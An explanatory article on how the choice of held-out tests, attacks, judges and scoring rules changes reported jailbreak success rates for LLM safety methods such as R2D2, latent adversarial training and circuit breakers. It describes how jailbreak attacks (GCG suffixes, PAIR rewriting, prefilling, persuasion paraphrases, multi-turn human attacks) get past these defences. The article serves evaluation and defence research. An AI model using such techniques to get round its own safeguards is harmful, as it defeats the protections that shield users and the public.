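# How the choice of held-out tests has changed verdicts on language model safety training

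## How a held-out test produces a verdict on safety training

Safety training teaches a language model not to help with harmful requests. Researchers test it by keeping some requests, attacks or wordings out of the training and counting how often the model fails on these held-out examples. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported that attacks made of ordinary text succeeded on 0% of harmful requests against Cygnet, a hardened version of Meta's Llama 3 model. Later that year, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that human testers who talked to Cygnet succeeded on 70.4% of harmful requests.

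Both numbers can be accurate, because they come from different tests.

### Refusals, attacks and three kinds of defence

The usual starting point is refusal training. After pre-training, a model will continue a harmful passage about as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, until it declines requests it recognises as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attacker's task as searching all possible sequences of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for one that produces a response a judge marks as meeting a harmful goal. Because these sequences can be any length and need not make sense, a test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

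In prompt injection, the victim is the user, whose request is innocent. An attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from the user's task.

Three kinds of method try to improve on plain refusal training:

- Adversarial training alters inputs until the model fails, then trains the model to behave safely on them. R2D2, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, keeps a pool of attacks and goes on strengthening them as the model learns.
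- Representation-level defences change or monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer, instead of supervising only its output text. Circuit breakers, the main ingredient of Cygnet, disrupt the activations that accompany harmful text, so that the model stops producing it coherently.
- Specification reasoning trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used it for its o1 models.

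### The test, step by step

The tester first chooses a set of behaviours. Each behaviour is one harmful request, on which many attacks can be tried. HarmBench has 510 behaviours. Of these, 110 come with an image and 400 are text: 200 plain requests, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and they forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. Papers often use fewer behaviours. The Cygnet figures come from 240, which are the text behaviours in the test set excluding those about copyright.

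JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Each is paired with a harmless behaviour on the same topic, which helps to identify models that refuse everything. The two benchmarks are not fully independent, since 27 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours come from HarmBench or from a related competition dataset.

A bad choice of behaviours can spoil a test before any attack runs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the ten political requests in another team's set of supposedly harmful prompts. Complying with the request would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case. Seven others were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a model that answered all ten had not obviously done much wrong.

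The tester next chooses the attacks and, with them, a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they control and what resources they have. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs access to the model's weights and optimises a string of text attached to the request. It made about 256,000 queries per behaviour in JailbreakBench's set-up. PAIR only needs to send messages. It uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request based on the replies, and it averaged between 30 and 88 queries, depending on the target.

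The choice of attack alone can determine the verdict. Chao and colleagues tested three attacks on Llama 2, using the same 100 behaviours and the same judge. The success rate was 0% for PAIR, 3% for GCG and 90% for an attack that combined a hand-written template with random search.

The tester then has to choose the settings under which the model answers. Both benchmarks make the model pick its most probable next token every time, which makes results repeatable, but deployed chatbots usually sample with some randomness. The model generates 512 tokens per answer in HarmBench and 150 by default in JailbreakBench. Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length could change the measured rate by up to 30% when older judges that matched strings of text scored the answers.

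Smaller details of a test also affect its result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the GCG attack against one Llama 3.1 model with several defensible set-ups, which differed in things like the chat template and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

A judge then marks each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Finally, the tester combines the marks into a single number, and there is more than one way to do this.

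### Attack success rate

Call the behaviours $y_1,\dots,y_n$. An attack turns behaviour $y_i$ into $K$ attempts $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iK}$. The model $M$ gives a response $M(x_{ik})$ to each, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if that response is harmful with respect to $y_i$ and 0 if it isn't. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\big(J(M(x_{i1}),y_i),\,\dots,\,J(M(x_{iK}),y_i)\big)$$

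where $C$ is the rule for combining attempts on one behaviour. Every decision in the test has a place in this expression. The choice of behaviours fixes the $y_i$ and $n$. The attack and the threat model fix the attempts and how many there are. The sampling settings sit inside $M$, which stands for the model as configured. The split, the rule that decides what goes into training and what stays back for the test, restricts which $y_i$ and $x_{ik}$ the defence may have met beforehand.

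The choice of $C$ has a very large effect. If $C$ takes the average, as in HarmBench's formula, extra attempts make the estimate steadier but don't push it up. If it takes the maximum, a behaviour counts as a success when any of its $K$ attempts succeeds, and the result is an at-least-one rate. Suppose each attempt on a behaviour succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success is then $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

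Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 responses per behaviour to choose from, while GCG had one. In a separate experiment, they sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak and drew fifty responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

Judge errors enter through $J$. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single attempts, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average the test will report

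$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly misses on the first model and mostly false alarms on the second. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the expression approaches $f$, so a very low measured rate for a strong defence may consist mostly of the judge's false alarms.

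### Three senses of "held out"

In the least demanding sense, a test is held out if it is absent from the training data. Zou and colleagues had a language model write their harmful training examples, then discarded any whose wording was too close to HarmBench's standard behaviours, using a cut-off of 0.3 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. A filter like this catches near-copies but can easily miss a request for the same thing in different words.

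Test material that is missing from the training data can still influence the finished model, because researchers try several settings and keep the ones that do best. A held-out test must therefore be kept out of model selection as well as training. Zou and colleagues picked their settings using fixed attack cases from HarmBench's development behaviours and kept the test behaviours out of that choice, as the benchmark's rules require. The attacks can fairly be called unseen in training, but it is more doubtful that they were unseen in selection, because the final evaluation also drew on HarmBench's attack suite.

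A team that uses the official judge to choose between versions of its method may likewise end up fitting the method to that judge's quirks, so JailbreakBench bars entrants from using its judge.

Someone deploying a model would most like to know how it handles material unlike anything used to train or select it. This sense of "held-out" is also the hardest to establish, because similarity is a matter of degree. R2D2 was trained against the GCG attack. Another attack, AutoDAN, uses a different search method, so it is nominally new. But both attacks push the model towards the same opening words of compliance, which the benchmark supplies. Beyer and colleagues treat this overlap as leakage, since R2D2 holds up relatively well against AutoDAN but is still susceptible to PAIR, which relies much less on those words.

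Zou and colleagues claimed Cygnet's 0% only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. The human testers could send further messages. The original split separated behaviours but did not hold out multi-turn conversations as a test, so the 0% was not evidence about them.

### How far chance can move a rate

Even with a clean split between training and test data, the result has sampling error, because a benchmark includes only a sample of the behaviours it could have tested. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations that use 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

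The usual 95% error bar for a measured rate $\hat p$ is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. At $\hat p=0$ its width is zero whether $n$ is 4 or 4,000, which is unfortunate, because zero is exactly the result that a strong defence hopes to report. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval (or a Bayesian one) for small tests. With $z=1.96$ the Wilson interval is

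$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a measured rate of zero the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. With 40 behaviours that is $3.84/43.84$, or 8.8%. The same formula gives the other entries:

| Behaviours | Measured 0% | Measured 10% | Measured 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 to 8.8% | 4.0 to 23.1% | 35.2 to 64.8% |
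| 100 | 0 to 3.7% | 5.5 to 17.4% | 40.4 to 59.6% |
| 240 | 0 to 1.6% | 6.8 to 14.4% | 43.7 to 56.3% |

A model with a perfect score on 40 behaviours could therefore still have a true rate of nearly 9%. The gap between Cygnet's two results is far too big to be explained by sampling error. The interval for the human result runs from about 64% to 76%, and the interval for the original result has an upper limit of 1.6%.

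Comparisons between two methods are less reliable. Beyer and colleagues rechecked a claim that o1 beat its rivals both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated that o1 responded properly to 92.8% of a public set of 250 harmless prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 88.8%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would still appear about 12% of the time. Beyer and colleagues accept the broader finding, but only because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets.

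If anything, the table understates the uncertainty. The formula treats behaviours as independent draws, but benchmarks contain clusters of similar requests, and Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals that ignore clustering are too narrow. The formula also leaves out judge errors and the set-up differences that moved GCG's result between 71% and 85%.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a change of verdict on a method, or of the ranking of two methods, when the test design changes. Either can happen without the other. A stronger attack tends to raise the attack success rate against every defence, which may be enough to refute a claim that one of them is robust while leaving their order unchanged. Li and colleagues tested three openly available defences against six automated attacks and then against human testers. The human testers did much better against all three, but the order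 of the defences stayed the same. Anyone who had called the best defence robust would have to retract that claim, though it would still be the one to choose among the three.

Cygnet did better than the plain circuit-breaker model under automated attacks but worse against human testers. This change in ranking is hard to attribute to a single cause, because the human testers had several turns, could adjust the randomness of the model's answers, and worked under a different review procedure from the automated attacks. Li and colleagues also took Cygnet's automated results from the original paper and may have used a different system prompt, so they warn against comparing its automated and human rates directly.

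A cleaner comparison changes only the attack. Zou and colleagues tested R2D2 and circuit breakers on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. GCG, the attack used in R2D2's training, succeeded on 7.8% of behaviours against R2D2 and 11.2% against circuit breakers. For PAIR, the figures were 59.9% and 23.3%. R2D2's 3.4-point lead on GCG is within the margin of error, which is about 5 points either way for 240 behaviours if the two results are treated as independent samples. The safer reading is that the two methods were roughly level on GCG and that R2D2 was far behind on PAIR.

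## How adversarial training and circuit breakers work, and what they first reported

R2D2 trains models on GCG attacks, while circuit breakers train them on harmful text without a preceding attack. A GCG test is therefore held out for circuit breakers but not for R2D2, so what counts as "held out" depends on a method's training objective.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, which tiny changes to the pixels could fool. The remedy was to search for the most damaging change to each training image, then train the classifier on the damaged version. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula:

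$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the training data $\mathcal D$, $y$ is the right output, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses $\theta$ to lower it. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large model, so training alternates between searching for a $\delta$ that raises the loss while the weights are fixed and adjusting the weights while $\delta$ is fixed.

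$T(x)$ is in effect a threat model built into the training. If the search found the worst change every time, a low loss would mean that the model withstands every change in $T(x)$, at least on the training requests. Even then, a low loss would give no assurance about changes outside $T(x)$.

Language models need two adjustments. Someone attacking an image classifier may be content with any wrong label, but a jailbreaker wants a particular harmful answer $\hat y$. The search therefore looks for the change that makes that answer most likely:

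$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The other adjustment is to the loss, because "don't say $\hat y$" is an incomplete instruction. Mazeika and colleagues use three parts, which they add together:

- The away loss, $-\log\big(1-f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big)$, penalises the model for giving the harmful answer a high probability.
- The toward loss, $-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)$, rewards a fixed refusal $y$ under the same attack.
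- The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, with no attack present.

The away loss shrinks quickly as the harmful answer $\hat y$ becomes less likely, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. But it applies to only one specific string, and a harmful reply can begin in many other ways. *MIXAT* (2025), which presents a later method, gives this as the reason for adding a toward loss. With only these two losses, the easiest solution would be to refuse everything, so the utility loss penalizes that.

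R2D2 and its two best-known successors all follow this plan, with some changes to the losses. They differ mainly in what $T(x)$ includes.

### R2D2 and optimised text

R2D2's attacker can add a string of text to the request. This is a realistic threat, but searching for an effective string is slow because text is made of discrete tokens, so the attacker can't improve the string through small, continuous changes. GCG uses gradients (the direction in which a small change would most improve the attack) to shortlist token swaps, then tests them. Mazeika and colleagues report that a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

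Generating attacks from scratch at every training step would have been impractical, so the method keeps a pool of 180 attacks. Each step takes eight from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains the model on the results. Every 50 steps, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model with the same base. On HarmBench's test behaviours, the attack success rates were:

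| Test | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores a branching tree of rewrites. Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2's gains were weaker on attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that broad robustness might need several different attacks in training. They thus disclosed R2D2's main weakness in their first report on it, where they also claimed the best GCG result of any defence that works by changing the model.

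Zephyr is an easy baseline to improve on, though. Its developers tuned it to be helpful and did not train it to avoid harmful answers, which is why it complied with two thirds of the requests when asked directly. PAIR did slightly worse than asking directly against Zephyr, but more than three times as well against R2D2, so it undid much of what the training had added. We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the attacks in training, because Zephyr lacked ordinary refusal training too.

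### Continuous adversarial training and input embeddings

A model's first operation is to turn each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by any amount, so gradients lead directly to a better attack. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the attacker there. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the attacker may replace it with $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, provided that $\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon$. They set the limit $\epsilon$ at between 0.05 and 0.1, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, and the search takes ten steps of the form

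$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the model per example, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward for R2D2. By their count, the whole of training takes at least 299 times less computation.

The drawback is that the altered embeddings generally match no real text, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether this training still helps against attacks that people can type, which isn't obvious.

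They also changed the away loss, because R2D2's version gave a much worse balance between safety and usefulness, and they couldn't find a setting that left the model both robust and useful. They minimised $\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)$ instead. This has no lower limit, so they added a cut-off to stop training from lowering it indefinitely. A second version of the method, CAPO, drops the harmless conversations and uses a preference loss that keeps the model close to the original.

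The test used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on the first 40 behaviours in HarmBench's test set. All three attacks produce text, so the training had included none of them. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training, against 40% for R2D2. The difference is clear even with 40 behaviours, since the 95% Wilson intervals (4% to 23% and 26% to 55%) do not overlap. PAIR still had high success rates against the Phi-3-Mini and Mistral models after continuous training. But the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack, which on 40 behaviours is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 8.8%.

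R2D2 has three reported PAIR success rates: 40% here, 47.8% in HarmBench and 59.9% in the circuit-breaker paper. The choice of test behaviours is enough to explain the 12-point gap between the last two, even if the model and attack were identical. A quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours ask for copyrighted material, and PAIR succeeded on only 11.3% of those. Excluding them raises HarmBench's figure to about 60%.

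Two further experiments bear on whether robustness to altered embeddings carries over to text. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma model with the CAPO loss but left out the attacks, its robustness did not improve, so at least for that model, the improvement depended on the attacks. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between how well several Gemma models withstood embedding attacks and how well they withstood GCG. This correlation is encouraging evidence that the robustness carries over to GCG, but weaker evidence that it carries over to PAIR, which doesn't use gradients.

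Theory has since offered some support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a much simplified attention model in which an attacker disturbs the last few examples in the input. It uses this model to explain why training on altered embeddings can protect against altered text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result, that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes that are quadratically longer. Both results concern suffixes or a mathematical stand-in for them, so protection against persuasive paraphrases would need a separate argument.

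### Latent adversarial training and hidden layers

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for every token. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the attacker alter these numbers. If $h(x)$ is the numbers at some layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, the attack adds a change $\delta$, replacing $g_\theta(h(x))$ with $g_\theta(h(x)+\delta)$. They attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, limited the size of the change separately at each layer, and altered only the numbers for tokens in the user's request.

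They perturb later layers because these represent more abstract features. Perturbing the model's internal representation of a request might stand in for many different wordings of it, while a suffix is only one wording. They present this as a hypothesis and conclude that their results support but do not confirm it.

The attacker uses the same two losses as the developer, one pushing the model toward an answer and the other pushing it away from one, but with the harmful and harmless answers swapped. Earlier versions of latent training only pushed the model away from its intended answer. Giving the attacker a harmful target greatly improved the defence against GCG and prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. On Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the usual utility loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model's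 predictions on harmless conversations.

Their main model combines refusal training, embedding attacks and latent attacks. For Llama 3 8B they also tested refusal training by itself, using toward and away losses without any attacker:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
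| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

AutoPrompt is an older method of optimising text, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

The middle column, refusal training alone, provides the control that HarmBench's comparison with Zephyr lacked. GCG's success rate falls by 18.8 points from the left column to the right, and refusal training alone accounts for 15.8 of them. PAIR is the exception, because refusal training alone left the model somewhat more vulnerable to it. PAIR's success rate fell below its starting point only when the training included attacks. The benefit of refusal training alone against GCG doesn't fit well with the Gemma experiment, where training without attacks achieved nothing, but the two studies differ in too many ways (model, loss,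 data) to say why. The table also doesn't separate the effect of latent attacks from that of embedding attacks, because the Llama 3 experiment added both at once.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method directly with R2D2 on Llama 2. Their method did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. They still found successful manual attacks on their Llama 3 model. *MIXAT* later retested Zephyr models trained with R2D2, continuous attacks or latent attacks. For each model, more than half of the behaviours could be elicited by at least one attack in the paper's set.

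### Circuit breakers, step by step

Unlike adversarial training, the circuit breaker method does not use an attacker during training. It takes very little compute because it doesn't have to search for worst-case attacks. Zou and colleagues trained each of their language models in 20 minutes on one A100.

Circuit breaker training needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous, because the model's behavior on these should stay the same. For Llama 3, the retain set also includes refusals, so that the training doesn't damage the model's existing refusals.

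When a model that already refuses harmful requests, such as Llama 3, reads one, its internal state may mostly represent refusal, and the training would then disrupt refusal instead of harmful output. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some training examples, leaving only the harmful answer. This cut the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training then uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has small trainable add-ons, called LoRA adapters, in layers 0 to 20. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Write $h$ for the frozen model's activations and $h'$ for those of the copy in training. On harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

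$$\mathcal L_s=\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\lVert h(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x_s)\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss pushes the new activations away from the old ones only until the two are at right angles.

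On text from the retain set, $x_r$, the retain loss is the plain distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal L_r=\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The balance between the two losses shifts as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal L_r$$

with $T=150$, and $\alpha$ set to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama 3. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting. This does little harm, since the two copies begin as the same model and there isn't yet any drift to correct. By the end each loss has a weight of $\alpha/2$.

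Adversarial training uses a toward loss to train the model on what to write in place of a harmful answer. The circuit breaker objective has no such term. Under attack, a model with circuit breakers often starts a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text.

Zou and colleagues used a cosine loss to push harmful activations toward right angles with their original direction. They also tried pushing these activations in a fixed random direction, as an earlier method for removing knowledge from models had done. On Llama 3, training with the random direction failed to converge. On Mistral, it produced a lower average attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but harmed conversational ability more. They chose the cosine loss for its balance of robustness and conversational ability.

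### The first results for circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues published their results in June 2024. They tested ten conditions on HarmBench, with HarmBench's own judge and a manual check of its decisions. "CB" stands for circuit breakers:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral + CB | R2D2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 + CB | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
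| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 17.5% | 68.7% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
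| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Internal activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **76.7%** | **9.8%** | **31.7%** | **38.1%** | **3.8%** | **0.8%** |

TAP-Transfer reuses attacks that TAP found on another model. The last two attacks act inside the model, one by optimising embeddings directly and the other by shifting activations in a direction associated with harmful output.

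Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, far better than any result R2D2 had shown against attacks other than optimised suffixes. R2D2 did better in only two of the ten test conditions, GCG and translation.

This average depends on which attacks it includes. For the original Llama 3, about two thirds of the total comes from the bottom three attacks, which require control over the start of the answer or access to the model's internals. Someone who can only type a message is limited to the first seven rows. Over those rows, circuit breakers reduce Llama 3's average from 17.8% to 2.4% and Mistral's from 72.4% to 10.1%, while R2D2's average is 27.6%. The methods rank in the same order and most of the relative improvement remains, but the original Llama 3 looks much less vulnerable than it does with the full average of 38.1%. The embedding result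 has held up least well, because later researchers got far higher success rates with a differently configured attack of the same type.

The comparison with R2D2 is between two finished models built from different starting models. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Mistral's instruction-tuned model, while R2D2 started from the base model and had only supervised fine-tuning. This difference could explain some of the gap between 31.7% and 9.8%.

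How much usefulness R2D2 appears to lose also depends on which paper's scores are used. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, Zou and colleagues reported 7.60 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, 7.53 with circuit breakers and 6.00 for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues had also reported 6.0 for R2D2, but only 6.5 for the same version of Mistral. R2D2 therefore appears 1.6 points lower than Mistral in Zou and colleagues' results and half a point lower in Mazeika and colleagues'.

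### The argument that the attack doesn't matter

Zou and colleagues had a theory of why their method should work against attacks nobody had tried yet. An attack succeeds only if the model writes something harmful, however the request is worded. To write it, the model must pass through internal states that represent the harmful content, and the researchers argue that these states don't depend on which attack was used. A developer can therefore cover the harmful outputs, which are a much better defined set, instead of trying to list every dangerous input.

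They add that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, while the defence can interrupt at any step.

Circuit breaker training uses no attacks, so it can't overfit to one. But the protection may still depend on the attack, because the rerouting loss only acts on states that the circuit breaker set produces, at two layers. An attack that gets the same content out of the model in another language, or in a disguised form, may produce states that the training didn't act on. Protection against such an attack depends on those states being close enough to the ones in the training data, which is a prediction about how the model generalises.

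Zou and colleagues examined the models' internal activations. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the modified Llama 3's activations began to diverge from the original's at layer 10, before the model had written a word of its own. When a key word was disguised by its spelling, Mistral's circuit breakers responded only after the model had started writing. These observations show the mechanism working as intended on a few examples of one kind of attack, but not how internal states compare across attack families.

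The main results give some reason to doubt that protection is strictly independent of the attack. AutoDAN succeeded on 93.4% of behaviours against the original Mistral and on none with circuit breakers, while PAIR's success rate fell only from 69.5% to 23.3%. This difference is hard to explain if only the harmful content of the output matters. One possible reason is that PAIR rewrites the request itself, so it may elicit milder answers that still count as harmful but look less like the training examples. Even then, the choice of attack affects which outputs the defence has to recognise. In Zou and colleagues' own experiments with separate categories of harm, protection likewise depended on how close the training data was to the test.

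### What "unseen attacks" meant

According to the paper's abstract, circuit breakers offer protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". "Unseen" is accurate with respect to the training data, because none of the ten conditions required a jailbreak prompt in the circuit breaker set.

The claim is less well supported when applied to development, because static attacks on HarmBench's development behaviours guided the choice of settings such as $\alpha$, and six of the ten conditions in the final table also come from HarmBench.

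The other four attacks (translation, prefilling, and the two that act inside the model) are more likely to have been new in every sense. But the experiments comparing different losses and training sets averaged results over six attacks, including prefilling and the attack on internal activations. If those experiments guided the design, these two attacks had some influence on it. The prefilling test was also fairly mild, since it used a generic opening for every behaviour, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a tailored one can be more effective.

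All ten conditions are also single-turn, a restriction that appears in the paper's conclusion but not in its abstract.

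## Which attack family is held out

Claims that a defence works on "unseen" attacks usually rest on holding out an attack family, a group of attacks that share a search method. GCG and its relatives form one family, and PAIR and TAP belong to another. Researchers train on one family and test on others, so the verdict depends on which family they hold out. In *MIXAT*, changing the held-out family reverses the ranking of two models.

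### Two models with opposite weaknesses

Both models descend from Mistral 7B, one of them by way of Zephyr. The first, R2D2, was trained on GCG suffixes. The other was trained on persuasive paraphrases from an attack called PAP, in which a language model rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies.

The suffix attack GCG succeeded on 0% of behaviours against R2D2 and 55% against the paraphrase-trained model. The paraphrase attack PAP succeeded on 65% against R2D2 and 2.5% against the other model. Which model a tester would judge much stronger therefore depends on which of the two attacks they hold out.

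The test used 40 behaviours, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points, but chance can't explain the wide gaps between the two models. On GCG, the 95% Wilson intervals are 0% to 9% for R2D2 and 40% to 69% for the other model. On PAP, they are 50% to 78% for R2D2 and 0.4% to 13% for the other model.

*MIXAT* also reports an at-least-one rate, which here covers six attacks plus the direct request. Both models score 77.5%, or 31 of 40 behaviours.

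| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Hand-written | Direct | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr) | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Continuous | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% |
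| Latent (KL) | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 37.5% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| Latent (SFT) | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixed | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Mixed, with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The continuous row shows results for the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues released. It resists suffixes and hand-written templates well, but each of the three attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request succeeds about 40% of the time.

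The rows for latent adversarial training are weaker evidence. Nobody had published a Zephyr model trained this way, so the researchers trained two with the public code, each using a different method to preserve usefulness. The KL version gained little robustness. The SFT version has the lower at-least-one rate, but attacks on it fail partly because it does little of anything. It scored 22.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, and complied with only 45% of a set of simple harmless requests. The researchers also retrained the published latent model for Llama 3 and failed to match it. Attacks succeeded on 67.5% of behaviours with their version and 40% with the published one, so these rows may understate what the method can do.

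### Why mixed training did better

Mixed training combines paraphrases with the embedding attack from continuous training. Write $R(x)$ for the set of paraphrases of a request $x$. The training attacker may use any input in

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

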